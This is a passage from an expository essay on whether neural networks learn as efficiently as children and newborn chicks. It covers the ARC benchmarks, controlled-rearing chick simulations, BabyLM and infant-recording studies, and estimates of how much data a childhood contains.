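All the terms on the right except skill come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a task's solution that does not follow from the best solution to the training examples. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contained at the start. Experience is the relevant information it has gained since then, so a trillion tokens of celebrity news would barely lower a model's score on a puzzle about shapes. The lookup table in the first section scores close to zero because its experience is enormous and it faces only situations like those it has stored.

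No algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program in general, so nobody can apply the formula directly. Some readers also reject the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) supports treating skill-acquisition efficiency as a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's practical substitute was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows three or four pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker must apply that rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, a small block in the corner indicates how far to rotate a green shape. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or school knowledge. Chollet assumes only that test-takers have priors like those in Spelke's core knowledge, such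 as the idea of an object.

Ordinary language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet estimates that they grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and early 2025, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, while their scores rose from 0% to around 10%. He says a reader of his book would easily exceed 95%. This was the period's best evidence that scaling data has a practical limit, because developers had supplied vastly more data of the same kind and gained very little.

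In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC, and 88% when it used far more computing power. OpenAI had included ARC's public training puzzles in o3's training and had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. Chollet calls this *test-time adaptation*, meaning that the system searches or learns while it works on the puzzle, and he sees it as proof that scaling up pretraining had not been enough. But o3 was still a neural network built on pretraining, and it lacked the rule-based reasoning system that Marcus had recommended.

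Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, with puzzles that are harder to solve by brute computing power. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to discover the goal and what the controls do, and doing so in fewer actions earns a higher score.

| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 | 76% | about $200 a puzzle |
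| 1 | December 2024 | o3, more computing | 88% | over $20,000 a puzzle |
| 2 | November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% | $0.20 a puzzle |
| 2 | December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | 91.25% | – |
| 3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | below 1% | – |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% | $26,000 for the whole test |
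| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept | 99.9% | $19,000 for the whole test |
| 3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard set-up | 81.2% | – |
| 3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning kept | 100% | – |

The o3 figures are from Chollet's textbook, and the 2025 competition result is from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The low scores from spring and summer 2026 are from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The September Astra results are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December Astra results are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

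Costs have fallen as strikingly as scores have risen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 using four modest chips for twelve hours. If such a chip rents for about a dollar an hour, the run cost about 20 cents for each of 240 puzzles. Chollet's complaint that o3's performance felt like cracking a code with a supercomputer no longer applies.

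Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is more direct evidence about sample efficiency. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so within the test a network learned new games faster than people do. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as compact logical rules and used them to plan. Tsividis's EMPA had worked in a similar way, but only because its designers built in the language for the rules.

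Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this impressive and felt vindicated because he had argued for symbolic world models for years. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the system worked or how robust the ability was. A model can also reach a correct answer without using the intended rule, so *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can apply the same rule to closely related cases.

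### Do the puzzles favour human eyes?

People see an ARC grid as a picture, whereas many systems receive it as rows of digits. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, pointed out that the same puzzle is much harder for people too when it is written as digits. They suspected that models that take images as input were failing at perception rather than reasoning.

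To separate perception from reasoning, researchers had a model describe each picture in words, one picture at a time so that the descriptions could not give away the rule. A model then tried to work out the rule with the help of these descriptions. On three collections of ARC-like puzzles, this worked much better than giving a model the pictures alone. A weak model with descriptions from a strong one came close to the strong model's own score. The researchers also read through the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to errors of perception.

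This makes low ARC scores weaker evidence of poor reasoning, but it helps the defenders of networks less than it seems to. The instructions for the descriptions told the model to pay attention to objects, colours and shapes, as people naturally do. Knowing which patches of colour form an object is a large part of what Spelke, Lake and Chollet mean by a prior. People also became much slower at the video game that Dubey and colleagues disguised once they could no longer pick out the objects. The missing ability may be perception, but common sense depends on this kind of perception.

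High scores on ARC are open to a similar objection. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that ARC mostly tests perceptual abstraction, such as recognising that two shapes are both triangles, rather than the conceptual abstraction used in science. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

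Results from small networks support that suspicion. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated the grids as images and trained a network only on ARC puzzles, then trained it further on each new puzzle's examples. It solved 60.4% of ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half. CompressARC, which ARC Prize honoured in 2025, trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, and solves between 20% and 34% of puzzles.

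These results count against the belief that networks always need huge amounts of data. Vakde's network needed only about a thousand puzzles to beat many large language models. But he notes that every concept in the test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, which is not true of everyday life. Hand-written priors can also replace data. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. An ARC score alone therefore can't show whether a system has few-shot generalisation that would carry over to doors and fences.

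### The data behind each new skill

Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that models have improved mainly because companies have given them more and better data, and that the training method has hardly become more efficient. As evidence, he points to the industry that supplies this data, which earns billions of dollars a year. Firms such as Mercor and Surge recruit specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, or lawyers to write realistic securities filings.

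Reinforcement learning explains part of this demand. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes many attempts at the same problem, where a student might make one or two, and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will produce about ten successes to learn from in a thousand attempts, but one that succeeds once in a million will almost certainly produce none, leaving nothing to reinforce. Companies therefore pay experts for worked examples that raise the chance of success enough for this training to work.

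Patel also points to how quickly rivals catch up. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that open models lag the best closed ones by about four months. Anyone can collect a closed model's answers and train on them, but its design is secret, so he infers that data drives most of the progress. This is plausible but uncertain, because designs can also spread when researchers change employers and publish their methods.

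Sutskever made a related argument in his November 2025 interview, comparing two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said current models are like the first student but even more extensively trained, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more. This would explain why a model can excel in tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

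Sutskever also answered the argument that evolution explains the efficiency gap. Our ancestors needed sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people may well inherit strong priors for them, but our ancestors did not write software. If people still learn programming from relatively little practice, he thought, they probably have a better general method of learning. A defender of the evolutionary argument could say that programming draws on older abilities, such as language and planning. Sutskever's point is still the strongest reason to think that inherited priors don't fully explain the gap.

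### Learning that ends with the conversation

Defenders of language models think that Patel and Sutskever are comparing the wrong things. They argue that pretraining and reinforcement learning build the learner, as evolution and childhood do, and that its efficiency should be judged by what it can then learn from a prompt.

Large language models can learn remarkably well from a small number of examples. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated example sentences, not the grammatical explanations. The model was still learning from a few hundred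 examples, though perhaps not in the way a linguist would.

The main answer to this defence is that the learning does not last. The next conversation starts with the same parameters, so the model is no better at Kalamang than before. In a 2025 essay Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student tries to play from the notes. Notes are useful, but a musician improves through practice, and each student leaves before practice can change how they play.

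The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is about the same weakness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly partly because the test software did not retain its reasoning. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compress older parts of the record. ARC Prize reports Astra's scores under both set-ups. The standard one carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep, and the two scores differ by 37 percentage points.

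Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats this as a reason to discount the higher score. It seems odd to praise a learner's efficiency while making it forget its own thoughts, a condition no human player faces. But the gap shows how much these models depend on an intact record of what they have just done. Frieder's system stored confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, and reached 76% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. These files last as long as someone keeps them, so the saxophone comparison is now too pessimistic for anything a model can write down. It applies better to skills nobody can put into words, such as catching a ball.

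### Open problems and everyday work

By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks of points and lines that had been open for decades. The same model had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although people can solve every game in it. Faisal reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in the same year.

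A proof that nobody has found before cannot be in the training data. These results therefore refute the idea that such systems can only look up stored answers, at least in mathematics. They also make it harder to argue that networks cannot combine things they have learned in new ways. Yet they are weak evidence about sample efficiency, because the models were trained on enormous amounts of mathematical text and practice. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, since a program can often check an answer and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Someone moving a sofa down a narrow staircase has no such program and may not get many attempts.

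Epoch AI gave six recent models office tasks from its own research and writing. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying which findings mattered.

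## Machines trained on what a chick or a child sees and hears, 2021 to 2026

A language model that falls short at an office job learned by a different method than a good employee did, and from different data, so nobody can tell which difference is responsible. Most comparisons between networks and living learners have this weakness. Since 2021, several research groups have tried to remove the difference in data by training networks on what a young animal or a child saw or heard.

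These experiments are the most direct test of the efficiency claim. They cannot settle the ceiling claim, because they deliberately use little data. The strictest use controlled rearing with newborn chicks, which can walk on their first day and grow up without their mother.

### One object for a week

Justin Wood, now at Indiana University, published the basic experiment in 2013. His chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. During the first week, the only object it saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. Young chicks become attached to the first prominent moving thing they see, normally their mother, and stay close to it. This behaviour, called *imprinting*, allowed Wood to measure what a chick recognised without training or rewarding it.

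In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object. The unfamiliar object always appeared at the angle the chick was used to, so on most trials its image was closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had grown up seeing than the familiar object's image was. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that 87% of the chicks reliably recognised the familiar object across the new views.

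### A virtual copy of the chamber

In 2021 Donsuk Lee, Wood and colleagues rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and trained convolutional networks on the view from inside. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. But a convolutional network's repeated pattern detectors give it a helpful prior before any training.

In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested a harder case, the *vision transformer*. This model cuts an image into small squares and uses attention, the mechanism found in language models, to learn how the squares relate. It has no built-in assumption that neighbouring squares belong together, and most researchers thought it needed enormous amounts of data.

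A simulated chick moved around the virtual chamber, turning its body and tilting its head, while a camera on its head recorded ten small images a second. The researchers collected 80,000 images, or a little over two hours of viewing, for each of the four versions of the experiment (two objects, each shown from the front or the side).

The transformer received no labels. It converted each image into a list of numbers, and training adjusted the network until images close together in time had similar lists. For the image at time t, the loss was

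−log [ (e^(s(t, t+1)/τ) + e^(s(t, t+2)/τ)) ÷ Σ e^(s(t, k)/τ) ],

where s(t, k) is the similarity between the lists for images t and k, the sum covers all the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant, here 0.5. The loss is low when the next two images have lists much closer to that of image t than the rest do. An object looks slightly different from one moment to the next but is still the same object, so this training makes the network less sensitive to changes of angle. Chicks also rely heavily on timing when they learn to recognise things.

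For the test, the researchers froze each network's parameters and added a simple classifier, which they trained on labelled images to tell the two objects apart. In one version, they trained the classifier on 11 of the 12 ranges of angles and tested it on the twelfth. The networks did as well as the chicks or better. In a harder version, they trained the classifier on one range and tested it on the other 11, and the networks still did about as well as the chicks. Pandey and colleagues concluded that transformers need no more data than newborn visual systems.

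### How equal the data were

The experiment matched what the chicks and the network could see in the chamber, but not the number of images. Pandey and colleagues roughly estimate that if a brain takes a learning step every tenth of a second and a chick sleeps half the time, the chick takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, or about 3 million in the week. The network had far fewer different images, but it went through them 100 times.

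| | Chick, first week | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Different images | about 3 million | 80,000 |
| Images processed, counting repeats | about 3 million | 8 million |
| Labelled images for the classifier | none | 11,000 |

By this count, the chick and the network processed similar numbers of images, within a factor of three. In Patel's comparison, models used at least 50,000 times as much text as people. The estimate for the chick is uncertain, though, because it is based on a rhythm in the cortex of about ten cycles a second, which may not correspond to separate images, and because successive views of a nearly empty room hardly differ.

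The classifier is a more serious problem. The chicks received no labels and had never seen the second object before the test. In the easier version, the classifier was trained on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges, so only one range was new. The harder version removes most of that help but still supplies 11,000 labelled pictures. The researchers also tried a method that used no labels. It scored clearly above chance, which is a weaker result than matching the chicks.

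So a chick's first week contains enough information for a general-purpose network to learn features that make an object recognisable from new angles. This does not show whether the network could use those features to decide which object to follow, as a chick does.

Later work compared mistakes as well as scores. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reported that networks trained to use timing did well and badly at the same angles as the chicks. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* reported that chicks that grow up seeing only line drawings do not learn to recognise objects, and neither do transformers trained on the same drawings, although convolutional networks do. A shared failure is good evidence of a similar way of learning, because a network that was simply powerful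 would not be expected to fail where chicks do.

Wood draws a much broader conclusion. In the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*, he proposes that brains acquire their structure by fitting the patterns they encounter in space and time, with no innate knowledge of objects. He compares a developing brain to a protein, which folds into shape without a gene for each bend. His networks make his proposal plausible for recognising objects from new angles, but other experiments from his laboratory are harder to reconcile with it.

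### Simulated chicks that choose where to go

The network in the classifier test took no actions. Pak and colleagues instead gave simulated chicks control of their own movements. Each chick had a small convolutional network for vision and learned by reinforcement learning. It received no food or other outside reward, only a reward for novelty, such as when it saw images it had failed to predict. The researchers raised 312 simulated chicks for a million time steps each, then gave them the same tests as the real chicks.

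Every real chick imprinted on its object, but 37% of the simulated chicks did. When the object was shown from new angles, 87% of the real chicks recognised it, compared with 5% of the simulated ones. Another 21% of the simulated chicks consistently went to the wrong object, because its picture was more similar to the one they had grown up with.

Poor vision is probably not the main cause of this very large gap, because similar convolutional networks had learned suitable features in the same chambers when they did not have to act. An agent rewarded for novelty has little reason to stay beside an object it already knows, whereas a real chick hatches with a drive to do so. The result therefore fits Marblestone's suggestion that evolution supplies rewards as well as learning rules. Even in the right surroundings, most of the simulated chicks learned the wrong thing or nothing in particular, which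 shows how much a missing prior can impair learning.

Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, tested whether real and simulated chicks could separate an object from its background. The chicks grew up with one object turning in front of one background, and then had to recognise it in front of others. All the real chicks succeeded, but none of the simulated ones did, although the researchers tried several kinds of learning algorithm. The simulated chicks had learned the object and its background as a single pattern.

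Common sense about objects depends on knowing where one ends and another begins, so this failure is more damaging than the one with new angles. But it counts against particular algorithms of modest size, and a better design might succeed. Samantha Wood, a co-author of several of these studies, was more hopeful in a March 2026 talk, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*. She claimed that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when a general-purpose network controls a body well suited to its task. An animal inherits its body, so on this view the network still needs a prior, though not one that consists of knowledge.

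### Objects that vanish

The looking-time studies of infants did not settle whether babies have to learn that hidden objects continue to exist. In 2024 Justin Wood, Tomer Ullman, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues tested whether newborn chicks have to learn it.

In their first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a virtual object that never went behind anything. Their food came in transparent containers, so they never saw one thing hide another. Then two screens appeared in the virtual room, and the object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more time near that screen, at least for about the first half minute. In a harder version, a screen slid over to the object, covered it and carried it back to the screen's original place. Seven of the eight chicks preferred that screen, although they had last seen the object somewhere else.

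In their second experiment, the researchers showed another eight chicks thousands of examples of an object going behind a screen. Four of the chicks saw the object reappear where it had gone, while the other four always saw it reappear from behind the opposite screen. In the test that followed, all eight chicks went to the screen where the object had disappeared, so four days of seeing only contrary examples had made no measurable difference.

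A network trained only to predict what comes next in the second group's world would presumably learn that objects jump. The chicks' expectation must therefore come from something other than what they saw after hatching. It may be an assumption built into the way their brains learn. It may come from a kind of practice inside the egg, where waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before there is anything to see. Or the chicks may have a fixed reflex, controlled by an older part of the brain, that keeps them close to where something important should be and requires neither learning nor any idea of a hidden object.

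The study tested only sixteen chicks, but their preferences were strong and nearly unanimous. The result is the best evidence yet for Zador's reply in a case that clearly belongs to common sense. It is also a problem for anyone who cites animals as models of efficient learning, because the chicks did not learn this from their data at all.

### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Researchers cannot raise a child in a chamber, so they record ordinary childhoods. A boy known as Sam wore a camera on his head for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of the recordings, roughly 1% of Sam's waking hours in that period, and published the results in *Science* in 2024.

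Their method resembles the one for the chicks, except that it pairs pictures with words. One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a transcribed sentence. Training makes the two lists similar if Sam heard the sentence while the camera recorded the frame, and different otherwise. The recordings supplied about 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances. A single pairing is unreliable because parents often mention things out of view, but over many pairings "ball" occurs with balls more often than with anything else.

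In the main test, the network had to pick which of four frames matched a word such as "ball" or "crib". Science News' *How do babies learn words?* reports that it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored about 67% on the same test. On this narrow task, training on one child's recordings worked nearly as well as training on roughly 10,000 times as many examples from the internet.

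The evidence is weaker than Scientific American suggested when it took this as a sign that learners can pick up word meanings quickly without preprogrammed assumptions. The main test covered 22 words, nearly all for things in Sam's own surroundings, while most two-year-olds understand about 300. The network's score fell to about 35% on clean pictures of objects from outside the recordings. Unlike any infant, it also received speech as written text, already divided into words. A researcher outside the team told Science News that such results are "existence proofs" of one way children might learn.

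Networks can also learn a good deal from a child's video without any words. Emin Orhan and Lake trained several on nearly 200 hours of video from one child, and the best reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. A toddler's camera often points at the floor, while most of ImageNet's pictures are carefully framed photographs.

### A hundred million words

Most research on learning from as much language as a child encounters uses text. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, limits training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Many children have heard 100 million words by their early teens. The training text includes transcripts of adults talking to children, children's books and film subtitles.

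The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people choose the intended sentence about 89% of the time.

Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel of the University of Oslo won the first contest by letting each layer of their model take different amounts of information from all earlier layers, not just the one before it. On the organisers' combined score, the model beat Llama 2, a Meta model trained on two trillion tokens. Many other entrants tried to imitate childhood by training on simple sentences before harder ones, but this mostly did not help.

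The same two researchers won again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which learns by predicting the next token and by filling in missing ones. It scored about 86% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, and about 81% after 10 million. A network can therefore learn most of the grammar in this test from no more words than a child hears.

GPT-BERT learned much less common sense from the same text. The 2024 contest included EWoK, which tests basic knowledge about objects, space and people. A model has to rate a sentence as more plausible in a situation that fits it than in one that does not. Guessing scores 50%, and GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words, scored only about 58%. Parents seldom explain that a cup falls when someone lets go of it, because a child can see that, but the model was trained only on text.

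No team in the contest has yet shown a benefit from adding pictures, although pictures ought to help. In 2024, no entry in the category for images and text together beat the organisers' own starting models. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, by a scientist whose group took part that year, describes the same difficulty and counts recombining the available data in new ways among the more successful ideas.

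Entrants also got around the limit on training text by reusing the same text, which the rules did not restrict. Some early winners went through theirs hundreds of times. The organisers found that entries that used more computation generally did better. For the third round, in 2025, they allowed at most ten passes through the text.

### The first thousand days of eight children

One of an infant's first problems is that speech has no gaps between words, a problem that a network trained on written text doesn't face. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, started from sound. Their Princeton group had put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes that recorded 12 to 14 hours a day for most of the children's first three years. The full collection, described in *First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026), totals about 1.18 million hours.

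For the learning experiment, Raviv and colleagues used speech from eight of the children, with between 1,900 and 6,600 hours for each, or 6 to 27 million words. They trained a separate network for each child, starting from random connection strengths and going through the days in order. One part of the network cut the sound into 20-millisecond pieces and sorted them into 512 types. A second part learned to predict which type would come next. The researchers counted a word as learned when this second part could confidently predict nearly all of the word's sounds in at least 15 places.

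The first child they modelled was a girl they call Coral. By about 15 months of simulated life, her network could distinguish 38 of the 39 English speech sounds, missing only the rare one in the middle of "measure". By 24 months it had learned thousands of words, including nearly all of the 649 on a standard checklist that parents fill in. The other seven networks learned in much the same way. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports that the study has since appeared in *Science*.

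The amount of speech mattered a great deal. With a tenth of each day's speech, Coral's network had learned none of the checklist words by 24 months. With 30% it had learned 80, and with 70% it reached about nine-tenths of its result with all the speech. A network of this kind needs most of the speech in a talkative household, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that a few scattered examples are enough.

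Antipov (2026), in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова*, recounts that the first version of Coral's network heard everything once and had learned no words by her second birthday. The researchers then added replay, in which the network goes back over recent speech at the end of each day, as a sleeping brain may do. To learn words, it needed to hear each day's speech 25 to 30 times in total. At eight hours of speech a day, that comes to at least 200 hours of training for each day of life. A child's brain could do the same only by replaying speech much faster than it was spoken. Rats' brains replay their movements through a maze at high speed, but nobody knows whether infants do anything comparable with words.

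The most impressive but least secure result is that, on average, the networks reached each stage of vocabulary within 22 days of the children they were modelling. Raviv and colleagues had used each child's own vocabulary record to adjust three settings in the matching network. One setting controlled when word learning sped up, and they based it on the age at which the child knew half the checklist, so some of the agreement is built in. Antipov reports that with identical settings the networks learned at almost the same pace as one another, although the children reached the halfway point anywhere from 12 to 22 months. Differences in what the children heard evidently do not explain why some of them learned words sooner.

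The networks also had an easier task in some respects. The researchers transcribed the recordings and had a speech program read them out in clear female voices. This removed noise and people talking over each other, but it also removed the natural melody of speech, which may help infants. And when a parent ticks "cup" on the checklist, the child knows what a cup is, whereas the network has learned only what the word sounds like.

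### The headlines of August 2026

*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, August 2026), an *MIT Technology Review* article based on interviews with experts rather than a new experiment, reports that infants learn language far more efficiently than chatbots do. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, said that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but that a GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator".

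His example closely matches an experiment he had published with Steven Feng and Noah Goodman in 2024. They trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from scratch on 29 million words of conversation with children, to test whether children learn efficiently because parents' speech is unusually good teaching material. The network learned no more from these conversations than from the same amount of other text, and a mixture of sources worked better. Putting the conversations in order of the children's ages made little difference. They concluded that children probably have a better method of learning rather than better data.

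That conclusion is reasonable for text, but the network received none of what a child sees, touches or tries out. Frank has said that AI needs more than language. The network that generated nonsense is also a poor guide to what is possible, because GPT-BERT learned much more grammar from a third as many words. No BabyLM model talks like a three-year-old, though, and the grammar test only required choosing the better of two sentences, which is far easier than holding a conversation.

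Similar headlines in 2025 were based even less on new measurements. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, announced a theoretical framework for how children build up language and suggested that engineers might have to redesign their machines from the ground up.

Frank (2023) pointed out that by middle childhood, people quickly master new games and devices, despite having had far less data than even the smallest language models that can learn a task from a prompt (in-context learning). Researchers have so far found in-context learning in networks trained on much more text than a child hears, or on artificial tasks designed to produce it.

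### Which abilities machines have matched

| Ability | Result with roughly a chick's or a child's data |
|---|---|
| Recognising an object from new angles | Matched, with the help of a labelled classifier |
| Seeking out that object and recognising it while moving freely | 5% of simulated chicks, 87% of real ones |
| Recognising an object in front of a new background | No simulated chicks, all real ones |
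| Distinguishing speech sounds and the sounds of words | Matched, with 25 or more exposures to each day's speech |
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | About 86%, compared with 89% for individual adults |
| Connecting words with things | 62% on 22 words, where guessing gives 25% |
| Basic knowledge of objects, space and people | About 58%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Learning a new everyday task from a few examples | Not demonstrated |

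Networks first succeeded at abilities that can be learned from regularities in the data itself, such as which views follow each other or which sounds go together. For these abilities, the usual claim that networks need thousands of times more data is wrong. The claim holds up much better for abilities that involve acting or connecting words with the world, which make up most of common sense. Even the successful networks went over the same data many times, so a network can learn from little data and still need a lot of training.

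## How much data a childhood contains: estimates from 2023 to 2026

The efficiency claim compares how much data a network and a child need, so it depends on how much a child takes in. A child receives tens of thousands of times fewer words than a leading language model, but by age four the child's eyes have sent the brain about as many bytes as the model received in training. Both estimates come from short calculations, which differ mainly in what they count.

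### Words heard and read

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated upper and lower bounds on the number of words a person hears and reads while growing up. In a talkative home, a child hears up to about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. By 20, someone who reads two or three books a week may have heard and read 400 million. In homes with very little talk, the rate is nearer 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by 20. The Princeton recordings of eight children contained 6 to 27 million words from at most three years, a monthly rate between these two.

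Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives a figure in the same range, 200 million tokens by adulthood. At 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day for 18 years, a person encounters about 210 million words, or 280 million tokens. *AI Learning Efficiency* uses a deliberately exaggerated rate of 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day and still gets only 105 million words by age four.

The largest training collections that developers of open models have disclosed hold about 40 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much as Frank's keen reader encounters and a million times as much as a 20-year-old from a quiet home has encountered. The gap would remain even if we assumed that parents talk more to their children.

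### Bytes through the eyes

Words are only a small part of what reaches a child. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) asked whether a three-year-old's training data is really smaller than a language model's, and LeCun made the best-known version of this calculation in 2024. It starts from the optic nerves, which carry signals from the eyes to the brain and have about a million fibres each:

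2 million fibres × 10 bytes a second × 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds an hour ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

Yann LeCun estimated that a child has received 1.15 petabytes of data, or 1,150 terabytes, by the age of four. This is 57 times as much as a language model receives when it is trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through the model's training text.

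The weak point in the estimate is the rate of 10 bytes a second per fibre. By March 2025, in Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), LeCun was using a tenth of that rate, or about 2 megabytes a second for both eyes. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, gives this lower rate as one byte a second per fibre. LeCun had also raised his figure for text to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. These changes lowered the child's total to 115 terabytes and raised the model's to 90, almost eliminating the child's 57-fold lead.

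### The correction of June 2026

In June 2026 a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI, redid the calculation and extended it to age 12. It took the rate per fibre from a 2006 study by Koch and colleagues, who recorded from guinea-pig retinas shown natural-looking scenes. They estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through its million fibres. That is 10 *bits* a second per fibre, whereas LeCun had originally assumed 10 *bytes*, or 80 bits.

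The two eyes also see much the same scene, so the post counts the second eye as adding only 20%. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds by age 12. The total is therefore

1 million fibres × 10 bits × 1.2 × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or 300 terabytes. The post compares this with 40 trillion tokens of text, which take up 80 terabytes at two bytes each. But English is so predictable that a good compression program could store it in much less space. At about four bits of real information per token, the text shrinks to 20 terabytes. Vision is ahead by about 4 times on the first measure and 15 times on the second.

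| What the estimate counts | Up to age | Child | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard in a quiet home | 20 | 30 million words | 40 trillion tokens | Text ahead 1,000,000 times |
| Words heard and read at 2,000 an hour | 18 | 210 million words | 40 trillion tokens | Text ahead 140,000 times |
| Words heard and read by a keen reader | 20 | 400 million words | 40 trillion tokens | Text ahead 75,000 times |
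| All the senses, in tokens (Patel's estimate) | 18 | tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | 40 trillion tokens | Text ahead hundreds or thousands of times |
| Vision at LeCun's 2024 rate | 4 | 1,150 terabytes | 20 terabytes | Child ahead 57 times |
| Vision at LeCun's 2024 rate | 12 | 3,450 terabytes | 20 terabytes | Child ahead 170 times |
| Vision at LeCun's 2025 rate | 4 | 115 terabytes | 90 terabytes | About equal |
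| Vision at the corrected rate, text as stored | 12 | 300 terabytes | 80 terabytes | Child ahead 4 times |
| Vision at the corrected rate, text compressed | 12 | 300 terabytes | 20 terabytes | Child ahead 15 times |

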